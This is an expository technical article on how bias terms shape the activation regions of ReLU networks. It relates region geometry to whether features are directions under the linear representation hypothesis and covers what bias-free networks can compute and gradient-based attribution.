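# Bias terms, homogeneous networks and whether features are directions

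## Neurons, biases and features as directions

A bias, in an artificial neural network, is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input before it computes its output. Training sets the biases along with the far more numerous weights, though some designers leave biases out. Without them, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes which neurons it switches on. This matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Many of them assume that networks represent properties of the input as directions in a vector space, and multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction.

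### One neuron in the plane

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds its bias b. An activation function then turns the result, the pre-activation w · x + b, into the neuron's output. The simplest common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, so it turns on only when the weighted input w · x exceeds −b. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe biases as modulating each neuron's activation threshold.

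A neuron with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −10 has pre-activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, so the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 separates the inputs that turn it on from those that don't. The weight vector is perpendicular to this line, so the weights set the line's orientation. The bias sets its distance from the origin, |b|/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, the distance is 10/5 = 2, and the nearest point on the line is (1.2, 1.6). This neuron is off at the origin. Changing the bias to +10 moves the line to the same distance on the opposite side of the origin, which makes the neuron on at the origin.

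A neuron's boundary depends only on the ratio of its bias to its weights. Doubling the weights from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and the bias from −10 to −20 doubles the output but leaves the boundary unchanged, so whether a bias of −10 is large or small depends on the weights.

Now set b = 0. The line becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, which has the same orientation and runs through the origin.

| Input | Output with b = −10 | Output with b = 0 |
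|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 7 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 14 |
| (4, 4) | 18 | 28 |

Along the diagonal, the neuron with a bias is off at (1, 1) and on at (2, 2), and its output more than quadruples from (2, 2) to (4, 4). The output of the neuron without a bias doubles whenever the input doubles, and no positive rescaling of the input turns that neuron on or off.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) subtracts the bias instead of adding it, so in its notation the first neuron above has a bias of +10.

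### Activation patterns and regions

A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a network stacks layers so that each receives the outputs of the one before. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. A region is the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern.

Regions matter because the network is affine inside each one, meaning it multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. Within a region, the same ReLUs are always on, passing their pre-activations through unchanged, and the rest always output zero.

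Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and no biases. The first layer's pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. For the input (1, 3) these are 1, 3 and −3, so the layer's outputs p, q and r are 1, 3 and 0. The second layer's pre-activations are −p + q − r, q and r, or 2, 3 and 0. The final layer subtracts the second of that layer's outputs from the first and adds the third, which gives 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The six hidden neurons are, in order, on, on, off, on, on, off. Every input with x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ produces the same pattern, and the network's output for these inputs is −x₁. For example, (10, 30) gives −10.

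Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some based on the activation pattern and others only on the function the network computes. Hanin and Rolnick point out that when an entire layer is off, many activation patterns yield the same function, so there are many regions under a pattern-based definition but only one under a function-based definition. They also show that for typical weights, most regions with different patterns have different affine maps, so the distinction matters little for most purposes. From here on, "region" means the pattern-based kind.

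### What rescaling does to a function

A function f is homogeneous (of degree 1) if f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive c, so scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. It is scale-invariant (homogeneous of degree 0) if f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c, so scaling the input does not change the output. For example, the length of a vector is homogeneous, while the angle it makes with a fixed axis is scale-invariant.

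The ReLU is homogeneous, since max(0, ct) = c max(0, t) when c is positive. Multiplying by weights and summing is also homogeneous. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, concludes from the ReLU's homogeneity that every ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c f(x), because the factor c passes through each layer to the output. Only adding a bias would break this, because w · (cx) + b equals c(w · x + b) only when b = 0 or c = 1.

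Multiplying the input to a homogeneous network without biases by a positive factor c multiplies every pre-activation by c. The signs stay the same, so the activation pattern does too. The position of the largest output also stays the same, so an image classifier predicts the same class. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), which studies networks with every bias set to zero, describes scaling an image as changing its contrast. It also notes a drawback, which is that such a network must return zero when its input is zero, even if the right answer is something else.

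### Activation space and features

All of this applies inside a network as well as at its input. The outputs of a layer's neurons form a vector in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often study the residual stream instead. The residual stream holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every attention block and MLP block adds its output to that vector. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP blocks are small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. Later parts of the model take these vectors as input, so a later neuron's boundary divides activation space much as the boundary of the neuron with weights (3, 4) divides the plane.

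A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. In the best-known example, retold by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a component of the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in both text and pictures, which is evidence that the model represents the bridge. When they fixed the component's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge in its replies. This change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses the representation.

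No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a feature a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They leave the shape of that structure open, which seems right, because defining a feature as a direction would make it true by definition that features are directions, when that should be tested.

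### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, with a feature's strength given by the length along its direction. Most later work uses the wording of Elhage and colleagues, "Features are represented by direction." In their notation, each feature fᵢ has its own vector Wᵢ, and when two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, likewise describe a weighted sum of feature vectors. The hypothesis concerns only the step from the features to the activation vector. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, since recognising a bridge in a grid of pixels, for example, takes many layers.

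One practical argument for expecting features to be directions is that a neuron in the next layer can pick up such a feature in one step. Each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights only have to point the same way as the feature. Extracting a feature stored in a curved arrangement would take more layers.

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features than that if their directions are not all orthogonal. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because activating one feature also registers slightly on others. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90%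 of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so with directions of unit length, a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. In the toy model, a bias of −0.31 before the final ReLU removes that false reading. It also lowers the true reading to 0.69, which the model can correct by using longer vectors. It is less certain that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in them as a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, the usual evidence for superposition, can arise without it.

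In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. They complain that much of this work treats the claim as a slogan. The strong version, that all features are linear, already has counterexamples, while no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some are. Their restatement first specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the data on which to test it. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b recover it from the activation vector h, as Wh + b, with an average error below a stated tolerance. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which takes an intervention to test.

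The accuracy of a linear readout can depend on how the feature is defined. The survey cites work on a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62–75% of the time, while readouts of whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time.

The restated version includes a bias, the constant b, which the 2022 formula lacks. For a yes-or-no feature, the newer test requires only that a flat boundary anywhere in activation space separate the yes cases from the no cases. This is much weaker than saying that a feature's strength is length along a direction.

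### Scaling and additivity

The 2022 paper's definition of "linear" combines two requirements that are easier to assess separately. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, distinguished them in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as "Intensity as Scaling" and "Composition as Addition".

- **Scaling:** twice the vector means twice the strength. If a feature at strength 1 is the vector (2, 1), then at strength 2 it is (4, 2).
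- **Additivity:** two features together give the sum of their vectors. If another feature on its own is (−1, 3), then the pair together is (1, 4).

Scaling and additivity don't guarantee each other. The ReLU scales exactly for positive factors but isn't additive, because max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) is 3, while max(0, 3 − 2) is 1. Conversely, the vectors for different features might sum exactly even if doubling a feature's strength changes its vector's direction as well as its length.

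Olah was mainly worried about a different confusion, between linear and one-dimensional features. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis because some language models arrange them in a circle. On Olah's account, a circular feature can still be linear, as long as each point on the circle moves straight outwards as the feature gets stronger and the feature as a whole adds to other features.

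He also mentions in passing that a bias can shift the zero point for all features at once. Suppose the activation vector is (5, 5) when no feature is present. A feature with vector (2, 1) then produces (7, 6) at strength 1 and (9, 7) at strength 2. The displacement from (5, 5) still scales with the feature's strength, but the raw vector does not, and the raw vector's direction no longer identifies which feature is present.

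### From boundaries to directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions an alternative to its own approach, which is to interpret networks through the polytopes, or regions, into which they split input space. This proposal connects the geometry of regions to the hypothesis about features. If every boundary passes through the origin, an input's region depends only on its direction. Do features then have to be directions?

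Whether features are directions depends on three questions. The first is geometric, namely what shapes regions take with and without biases and what a bias-free network can compute. The second is whether trained models have biases, or anything that has the same effect, and whether these are large enough to matter. The third is what we require of a feature, and whether facts about regions can establish scaling, additivity, or both.

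## How biases decide the shape of the regions

In a ReLU network without biases, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Adding biases creates bounded regions in some networks but not in others, and it doesn't reduce the number of unbounded regions.

### Counting the regions of one layer

The boundary of a neuron with d inputs is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a hyperplane in general. The n hyperplanes of a layer of n neurons divide its input space into regions. The counts below assume general position, which rules out coincidences such as parallel boundaries and, when there are biases, three lines meeting at one point. Random weights and biases avoid such coincidences with probability one.

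With biases, the number of regions is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites this as Zaslavsky's theorem. In the plane, the formula holds because the nth line crosses the n − 1 earlier lines at separate points. These points divide the line into n pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so the count runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

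Without biases, all the lines cross at the origin. The origin splits each new line into two pieces, so it adds only two regions. In d dimensions the number of regions is 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)], and each region is a cone.

Three neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ + b show the difference. They have eight conceivable activation patterns. When b = 0, the neurons can't all be on, because −x₁ − x₂ is negative whenever x₁ and x₂ are positive. By the same reasoning, they can't all be off except at the origin, a single point that doesn't count as a region. The other six patterns occur on six cones, which matches the formula's count of 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

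Now set b = 1. All three neurons are on where x₁ and x₂ are positive and x₁ + x₂ is less than 1. This region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The six earlier patterns still occur, each on an unbounded region, so there are 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. With b = −1, all three neurons are instead off in a triangle on the opposite side of the origin.

A single ReLU layer with biases, n neurons and d inputs generally has exactly C(n − 1, d) bounded regions, meaning regions that a large enough sphere can enclose. Tseran and Montúfar (2021) proved in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* that a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several affine functions, has at least this many bounded regions for almost all parameters.

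| Neurons (n) | Inputs (d) | Regions without biases | Regions with biases | Of which bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 5,051 | 4,851 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 524,288 | 616,666 | 92,378 |
| 40 | 10 | 585,500,736 | 1,221,246,132 | 635,745,396 |

In every row, the biased layer has exactly as many unbounded regions as the bias-free layer has cones, and the activation patterns explain why. If a pattern occurs without biases, then in some direction u every neuron's weighted input has the sign that the pattern requires. Suppose the same pattern occurs with biases at an input x. Moving from x in the direction u pushes every pre-activation further from zero, so the pattern never changes and the region is unbounded. A bounded region must have a pattern that never occurs without biases, like the all-on pattern of the triangle.

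### When biases produce no bounded regions

Many layers have no bounded regions, even with biases. A bounded region in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 faces, as a triangle needs three and a tetrahedron four. Each neuron supplies only one boundary, so a layer with n ≤ d neurons has too few to enclose a region.

Above that, the bounded share depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs. The number of bounded regions, C(n − 1, d), equals C(n, d) × (n − d)/n. When d is large and n is more than 2d, the total number of regions is about C(n, d) × (n − d)/(n − 2d), because the terms of the sum shrink almost geometrically below the largest. The bounded share is therefore about 1 − 2d/n. With n = 4d, a common ratio in the MLP blocks of transformers, the share is about half. It is already close to that in the last row of the table, at 52%, where d is only 10. With n = 2d, the share tends to zero as d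 grows.

These shares count each region once, whatever its size, so they don't measure the share of a network's actual inputs that fall in bounded regions.

If the first layer has fewer neurons than inputs, the network has no bounded regions, whatever its biases and however many layers follow, unless a skip connection carries the input past the first layer. This is because some direction is perpendicular to all the first layer's weight vectors. For a single neuron with weights (3, 4), that direction is (4, −3), because adding any multiple of (4, −3) to the input leaves 3x₁ + 4x₂ unchanged. Moving the input in such a direction changes no pre-activation in the first layer, and so none in any later layer. Every region therefore contains a whole line through each of its points.

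Such networks are common in research on regions. Hanin and Rolnick drew the regions of a network with three layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Since 784 − 64 = 720, every region of that network extends without limit in at least 720 independent directions. Fan and colleagues trained an MNIST network with seven neurons in its first layer, and almost all its regions appeared as triangles or quadrilaterals in a two-dimensional cross-section. Any bounded shapes in that cross-section are slices of unbounded regions, so small polygons in a cross-section are weak evidence that a network has bounded regions.

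It is harder to tell whether regions are bounded when the first layer is wide. Fan and colleagues also estimated how many faces regions have in a modified LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, by shooting random lines from a point inside each region until they stopped finding new faces. They found 1,677 faces per region on average, out of a possible 26,796. A bounded region in 784 dimensions needs at least 785 faces, so these regions have enough to be bounded, but they may still be unbounded.

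### Boundaries that bend

The first layer's boundaries are flat across the whole input space, while later ones can bend. Suppose that a first layer computes p = max(0, x₁) and q = max(0, x₂), and that a neuron in the second layer has pre-activation 1 − p − q. Its boundary depends on which first-layer neurons are on:

- Where both are on, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.
- Where only the first is on, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1.
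- Where only the second is on, it is the horizontal line x₂ = 1.
- Where both are off, there is no boundary, because the pre-activation is always 1.

These pieces join into one line that rises along x₁ = 1 to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), and then heads left. Both turns lie on first-layer boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick state the general rule that, inside any region of the earlier layers, a later neuron's boundary is part of a single hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary.

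The example also encloses the same triangle as before, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A single layer of two neurons can't enclose a triangle in the plane. Depth can therefore create bounded regions that the first layer lacks, provided the first layer isn't narrower than the input.

Heinecke and Hwang (2019), in *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the partition layer by layer. Within a region where the first k layers have a fixed activation pattern, the next layer receives an affine function of the input, so its neurons cut the region with flat boundaries. Adding a layer can therefore split existing regions but never merges them. Many combinations of patterns never occur, because a later neuron's boundary may miss a given region.

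*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the resulting formulas. Within a region, each neuron's pre-activation has the form v · x + a, where x is the input. The vector v combines the weights along all paths from the input to that neuron through neurons that are on. The constant a is the neuron's own bias plus the biases of earlier neurons, multiplied by the weights along the same kind of path. The region is the set of points where all these expressions have the required signs, so it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron. Half-spaces are convex, so the region is also convex, which means it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

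Within a region, the network's output has the form Vx + a, where the constant a is the region's net bias. The net bias can differ between regions even though the bias parameters are the same, because different neurons are on.

### Zero biases give cones at any depth

If every bias in a deep network is zero, rescaling the input by a positive factor leaves the activation pattern unchanged, as explained earlier. Any region that contains x therefore contains every positive multiple of x, which makes it a cone. The region is also convex, so it contains the midpoint of any two of its points x and y, and therefore their sum, which is twice the midpoint.

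Hein and colleagues' formulas lead to the same conclusion. If every bias is zero, every constant a is zero too, so every half-space has the origin on its boundary.

Boundaries in a bias-free network can still bend, but each piece runs outwards from the origin. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, whose first-layer pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂, one second-layer neuron has pre-activation x₂ − max(0, x₁). Its boundary follows the negative x₁ axis to the origin, turns by 45 degrees and continues along the diagonal x₂ = x₁.

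In a network with biases, multiplying the input and every bias by the same positive c multiplies every pre-activation by c, so the pattern stays the same. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that multiplying all the biases by c leaves the total number of regions unchanged. Making every bias ten times larger magnifies the arrangement of regions tenfold about the origin.

They use this rule to prove that setting all the biases to zero never increases the number of regions:

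1. In each region of the bias-free network, choose a point x at which no pre-activation is exactly zero. (Their definition of a region leaves out points where one is.)
2. The biased network has the same pattern at cx as it would have at x with all its biases divided by c.
3. When c is large enough, the divided biases are too small to change the sign of any pre-activation at x. The biased network at cx then has the bias-free network's pattern.
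4. Different cones have different patterns, so they lead to different regions of the biased network. It must have at least as many regions as there are cones.

Hanin and Rolnick expect the gap to be much larger than this proof guarantees. Every cone crosses the surface of a cube centred on the origin, and that surface has one dimension fewer than the input space. They therefore estimate that, with N neurons and d inputs, the number of cones grows no faster than about N to the power d − 1, while the number of regions with biases grows like N to the power d. Tseran and Montúfar proved an upper bound of order N to the power d − 1 on the average number of regions in bias-free maxout networks. In the table, 100 neurons in the plane give 200 regions without biases and 5,051 with them.

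### How many regions deep networks have

The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. Fan and colleagues cite an upper bound that multiplies the counts for the separate layers. With two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, each layer contributes a factor of 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, so the bound is 529³, or about 148 million.

Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum possible. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions per unit volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where N is the total number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. The constant T depends on how steeply the pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster. They argue informally that the total across the whole input space should be about N^d/d!, whatever the depth. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608. They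 trained networks of this size to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions started near 4,608, and across their memorisation experiments it never changed by more than a small constant factor.

Along a line, a new region begins wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so a neuron contributes many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. That takes steep slopes, or slopes and biases that fit together closely, and random initialisation rarely produces either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) showed that the average number of regions along an interval is proportional to the number of neurons times the interval's length.

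Without biases, a line through the origin meets only two regions, one on each side of the origin, but with biases it can meet many more. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines that each passed through the origin and a randomly chosen MNIST image. In a network with biases and 96 hidden neurons, they found roughly 96 regions per line throughout training. Rescaling a single image by every possible factor, positive and negative, would therefore take it through dozens of activation patterns. We can't tell from this count whether the changes happen at realistic brightness levels or only when the image is almost black.

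### Small biases

At the start of training, biases change the shape of the regions close to the origin. Hanin and Rolnick initialised their biases at random with a standard deviation of 0.001 and plotted the regions of a network with three layers of 64 neurons on a plane through the origin and two MNIST images. Outside a small radius, every region in the plane was infinite and close to a cone. As the biases grew during training, finite regions occurred farther from the origin. On a plane that passed through three images but not the origin, the cone-like structure was no longer visible, because such a plane can cut a bounded polygon out of an infinite cone.

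Tseran and Montúfar report a similar result for a maxout network with 100 neurons in three layers. They multiplied its usual random initial biases by 0.1. They describe most of the resulting regions as cones and the rest as small and concentrated around zero.

"Most" here has to mean most of the area in the picture, not most of the regions. Multiplying all the biases by 0.1 shrinks the arrangement tenfold but doesn't change the number of bounded or unbounded regions. In a single layer of 100 ReLU neurons in the plane, 4,851 of the 5,051 regions are bounded however small the biases are, as long as they remain in general position. With tiny biases, nearly all of the bounded regions lie very close to the origin, and the 200 unbounded ones cover almost all of the rest of the plane.

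The same reasoning explains an experiment that seems to contradict the rule about rescaling. Fan and colleagues used a network with three inputs and hidden layers of 80 and 40 neurons. They gave every neuron the same bias, either 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and found more regions as the bias increased. Going from zero to 0.01 can create regions, but going from 0.01 to 0.1 can't change the total, since it multiplies every bias by ten. The count still rose because the method detected a larger share of the regions. Fan and colleagues sampled 8,000 points uniformly from a cube of side 2 and counted the distinct regions that contained them. When the biases are small, random points seldom land in the tiny regions near the origin. Larger biases spread those regions out over the cube, so the sample hits more of them.

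### Far from the origin

A ray from the origin eventually stops crossing into new regions, however large the biases are. Each region is convex, so a ray can pass through it only once. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must end up staying in one. Hein and colleagues proved this for any network that computes a piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces, which includes convolutional networks and networks with skip connections.

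Let u be the direction of the ray and t the distance along it. In the last region, the output is f(tu) = tVu + a. Dividing by t gives Vu + a/t, which approaches Vu as t grows. Lindsey shows that this limit varies continuously with u. The rule about rescaling biases implies that f(tu)/t is the network's output at u when all its biases are divided by t. These divided biases shrink to zero as t grows, so the limit is the output at u of the same network without biases. Far from the origin, a network with biases therefore looks like its bias-free version, with one affine map on each cone.

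The net bias a remains, but it becomes small compared with tVu. For example, the neuron with weights (3, 4) outputs 4 at (2, 2) with a bias of −10 and 14 without one. At (200, 200), it outputs 1,390 with the bias and 1,400 without it.

The distance at which the neuron with the bias turns on depends on the direction. Along the diagonal, it turns on at about (1.43, 1.43). Along the ray through (100, −72.5), which is nearly parallel to its boundary, it doesn't turn on until that point. At any distance from the origin, the neuron is still off on some rays that turn it on further out, so the far regions are only approximately cones. The biased boundary stays two units from the bias-free one, but the angle between them, as seen from the origin, shrinks towards zero with distance.

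A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that depend on the differences between them. Far along a ray, these differences grow in proportion to distance, so the probability of one class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, because a classifier should give low confidence for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Adjusting the biases won't fix it in any direction where the bias-free network's scores differ, because those differences eventually outgrow any constant.

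They also note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image is arbitrarily far from the origin. Similarly, the limit describes the behaviour of a layer inside a network only if the layer's typical inputs are large compared with its biases, which needs to be measured in trained models.

### A bias as a weight on a constant input

A bias is a weight on an extra input, s, that always equals 1, because w · x + b = (w, b) · (x, 1). The neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 therefore becomes a neuron with weights (3, 4, −10) and no bias. Its boundary in the three-dimensional space of (x₁, x₂, s) is the plane 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10s = 0, which passes through the origin. The original boundary, the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, is the part of this plane where s = 1.

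The same trick, often called lifting, works for a deep network. Each hidden layer needs one extra ReLU neuron, which passes s to the next layer unchanged as long as s is positive. The result is a bias-free network with d + 1 inputs, whose regions are all cones. Every region of the original network, bounded or not, is the slice of one of these cones at s = 1.

The earlier triangle shows how a cone can have a bounded slice. After lifting, the three neurons have pre-activations x₁, x₂ and s − x₁ − x₂. All three are on when x₁ and x₂ are positive and their sum is less than s. These conditions define a three-sided cone that widens as s increases. Its slice at s = 1 is the original triangle, its slice at s = 0.1 is one tenth as wide, and at s = 0 only the tip remains. The other six cones meet the plane s = 0 in wedges, which are the six cones of the layer without biases. In general, a region is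 bounded exactly when its lifted cone meets s = 0 only at the tip.

The lifted network multiplies every bias by s, so it contains every version of the original with rescaled biases, including the bias-free version at s = 0. Lifting also lets us count the regions when there are biases. If we treat s = 0 as one more boundary, n neurons produce n + 1 hyperplanes through the origin of a space with d + 1 dimensions. The bias-free formula then gives 2 × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)] cones, half of which have positive s. For three neurons in the plane, half of the 14 cones gives seven regions.

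Whether a region is a cone or a bounded set therefore depends on which coordinates we count as the input, even when the neurons and parameters are the same. Rescaling x and s together never changes the activation pattern, but rescaling x while holding s at 1 can change it.

A network can therefore also have biases in effect without any bias parameters. Suppose that one pixel has the value 1 in every image of a dataset. A bias-free network trained on those images can use its weights on that pixel as biases for the other pixels. Its regions are cones in the full input space, but on the images it receives, rescaling the other pixels can change the activation pattern. The same could happen inside a network if one coordinate of an activation vector stays nearly constant across inputs. If the vector's length is fixed instead of one coordinate, a neuron with a bias turns on either within a circular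 cone around its weight vector or everywhere outside a circular cone around the opposite direction.

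## What a network without biases can and cannot compute

A ReLU network without biases can compute only homogeneous functions. With two hidden layers and enough neurons, it can compute every homogeneous function that a ReLU network with biases can. A single hidden layer isn't enough to compute even the median of three numbers.

### The output is a matrix times the input

If f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive c, then f(0) = 0, because f(0) has to equal c f(0) whatever c is. The predicted class stays the same along a ray from the origin, but the confidence changes. With scores of 1 and 0 for two classes, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 73%. Multiplying the input by 10 raises this to 99.995%, and shrinking the input towards zero brings it down towards 50%.

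The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Inside a region the network computes Vx + a, so its Jacobian there is V. Without biases the net bias a is zero, so f(x) = J(x)x exactly. Every region is then a cone, so J(x) depends only on the direction of x. In the bias-free network of Stargalla and colleagues, for example, the output is −x₁ wherever x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁. The Jacobian there is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by the input (1, 3) gives the output, −1.

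When a network has biases, multiplying its Jacobian by the input, J(x)x, leaves out the biases' net contribution to the output. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 outputs 4 at (2, 2), but its gradient times the input is 14.

The identity also holds for homogeneous functions that aren't piecewise linear. Differentiating both sides of f(cx) = c f(x) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives J(x)x = f(x) wherever f is differentiable. If f is homogeneous of degree k, meaning that f(cx) = cᵏ f(x), the same steps give J(x)x = k f(x). This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The theorem doesn't make f linear, because J(x) can vary with the direction of x.

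### Attribution with a single gradient

An attribution method divides a network's output among its inputs, for instance to show which pixels led to a classification. The simplest method multiplies each input by the output's partial derivative with respect to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function on which a purely gradient-based method fails, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input.

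Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness. The drawback is that approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

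For a homogeneous network with a baseline of zero, the path runs along a ray, and the gradient is the same all the way. Its average is simply the gradient at x, so integrated gradients and input-times-gradient give identical answers. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves this and extends it to other degrees. For degree k, the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so

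IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) xᵢ ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The function F(x) = x₁x₂ has degree 2. At the point (2, 3), its gradient is (3, 2), so input-times-gradient assigns 6 to each input, a total of 12. Halving these gives 3 each, which add up to the output of 6.

The reduction in computation matters most when attributions are part of training, for example when developers penalise a model for relying on the wrong pixels. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* cites a thirty-fold increase in training time from using integrated gradients this way.

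In a bias-free network, multiplying each input by its gradient also has the debatable features of integrated gradients. The function min(x₁, x₂) is homogeneous, and at (1, 3) both methods give all the credit to x₁. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, gives each input half, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective. The shortcut also matches integrated gradients only when the baseline is zero. An input that equals zero then gets no credit, even if the output depends on its being zero. For example, x₁ gets no credit for the output of max(0, x₂ − x₁) at (0, 1), although raising x₁ would lower that output.

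### One hidden layer

A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer always computes a linear function plus an even one, as Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) prove in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* They call this a two-layer network because they count the output layer. A function g is even if g(−x) = g(x) and odd if g(−x) = −g(x).

The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, whose right-hand side is z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If hidden neuron h has incoming weights wₕ and outgoing weight aₕ, the network computes

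f(x) = Σ aₕ ReLU(wₕ · x) = ½ Σ aₕ (wₕ · x) + ½ Σ aₕ |wₕ · x|

The first sum is linear, and therefore odd, and the second is even. If f is odd, the second sum must also be odd, because it equals f minus the first sum. Only the zero function is both even and odd, so the second sum is zero. The only odd functions such a network can compute are therefore linear, however many neurons it has.

A bias-free network with one hidden layer can't compute the median of three numbers. The median is odd, because negating the numbers reverses their order and leaves the same one in the middle. It is also homogeneous, but it isn't linear. The median is 0 for each of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a linear function that agreed with it at those points would be zero everywhere, but the median of (1, 1, 1) is 1.

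A ReLU network without biases can compute the median of three numbers a, b and c with two hidden layers. The median is their sum minus the largest and the smallest. The first layer can supply max(a, b) as a + max(0, b − a), with a itself written as max(0, a) − max(0, −a). The second layer then compares the result with c in the same way to get the largest number. The smallest number is minus the largest of −a, −b and −c, so the same construction gives it.

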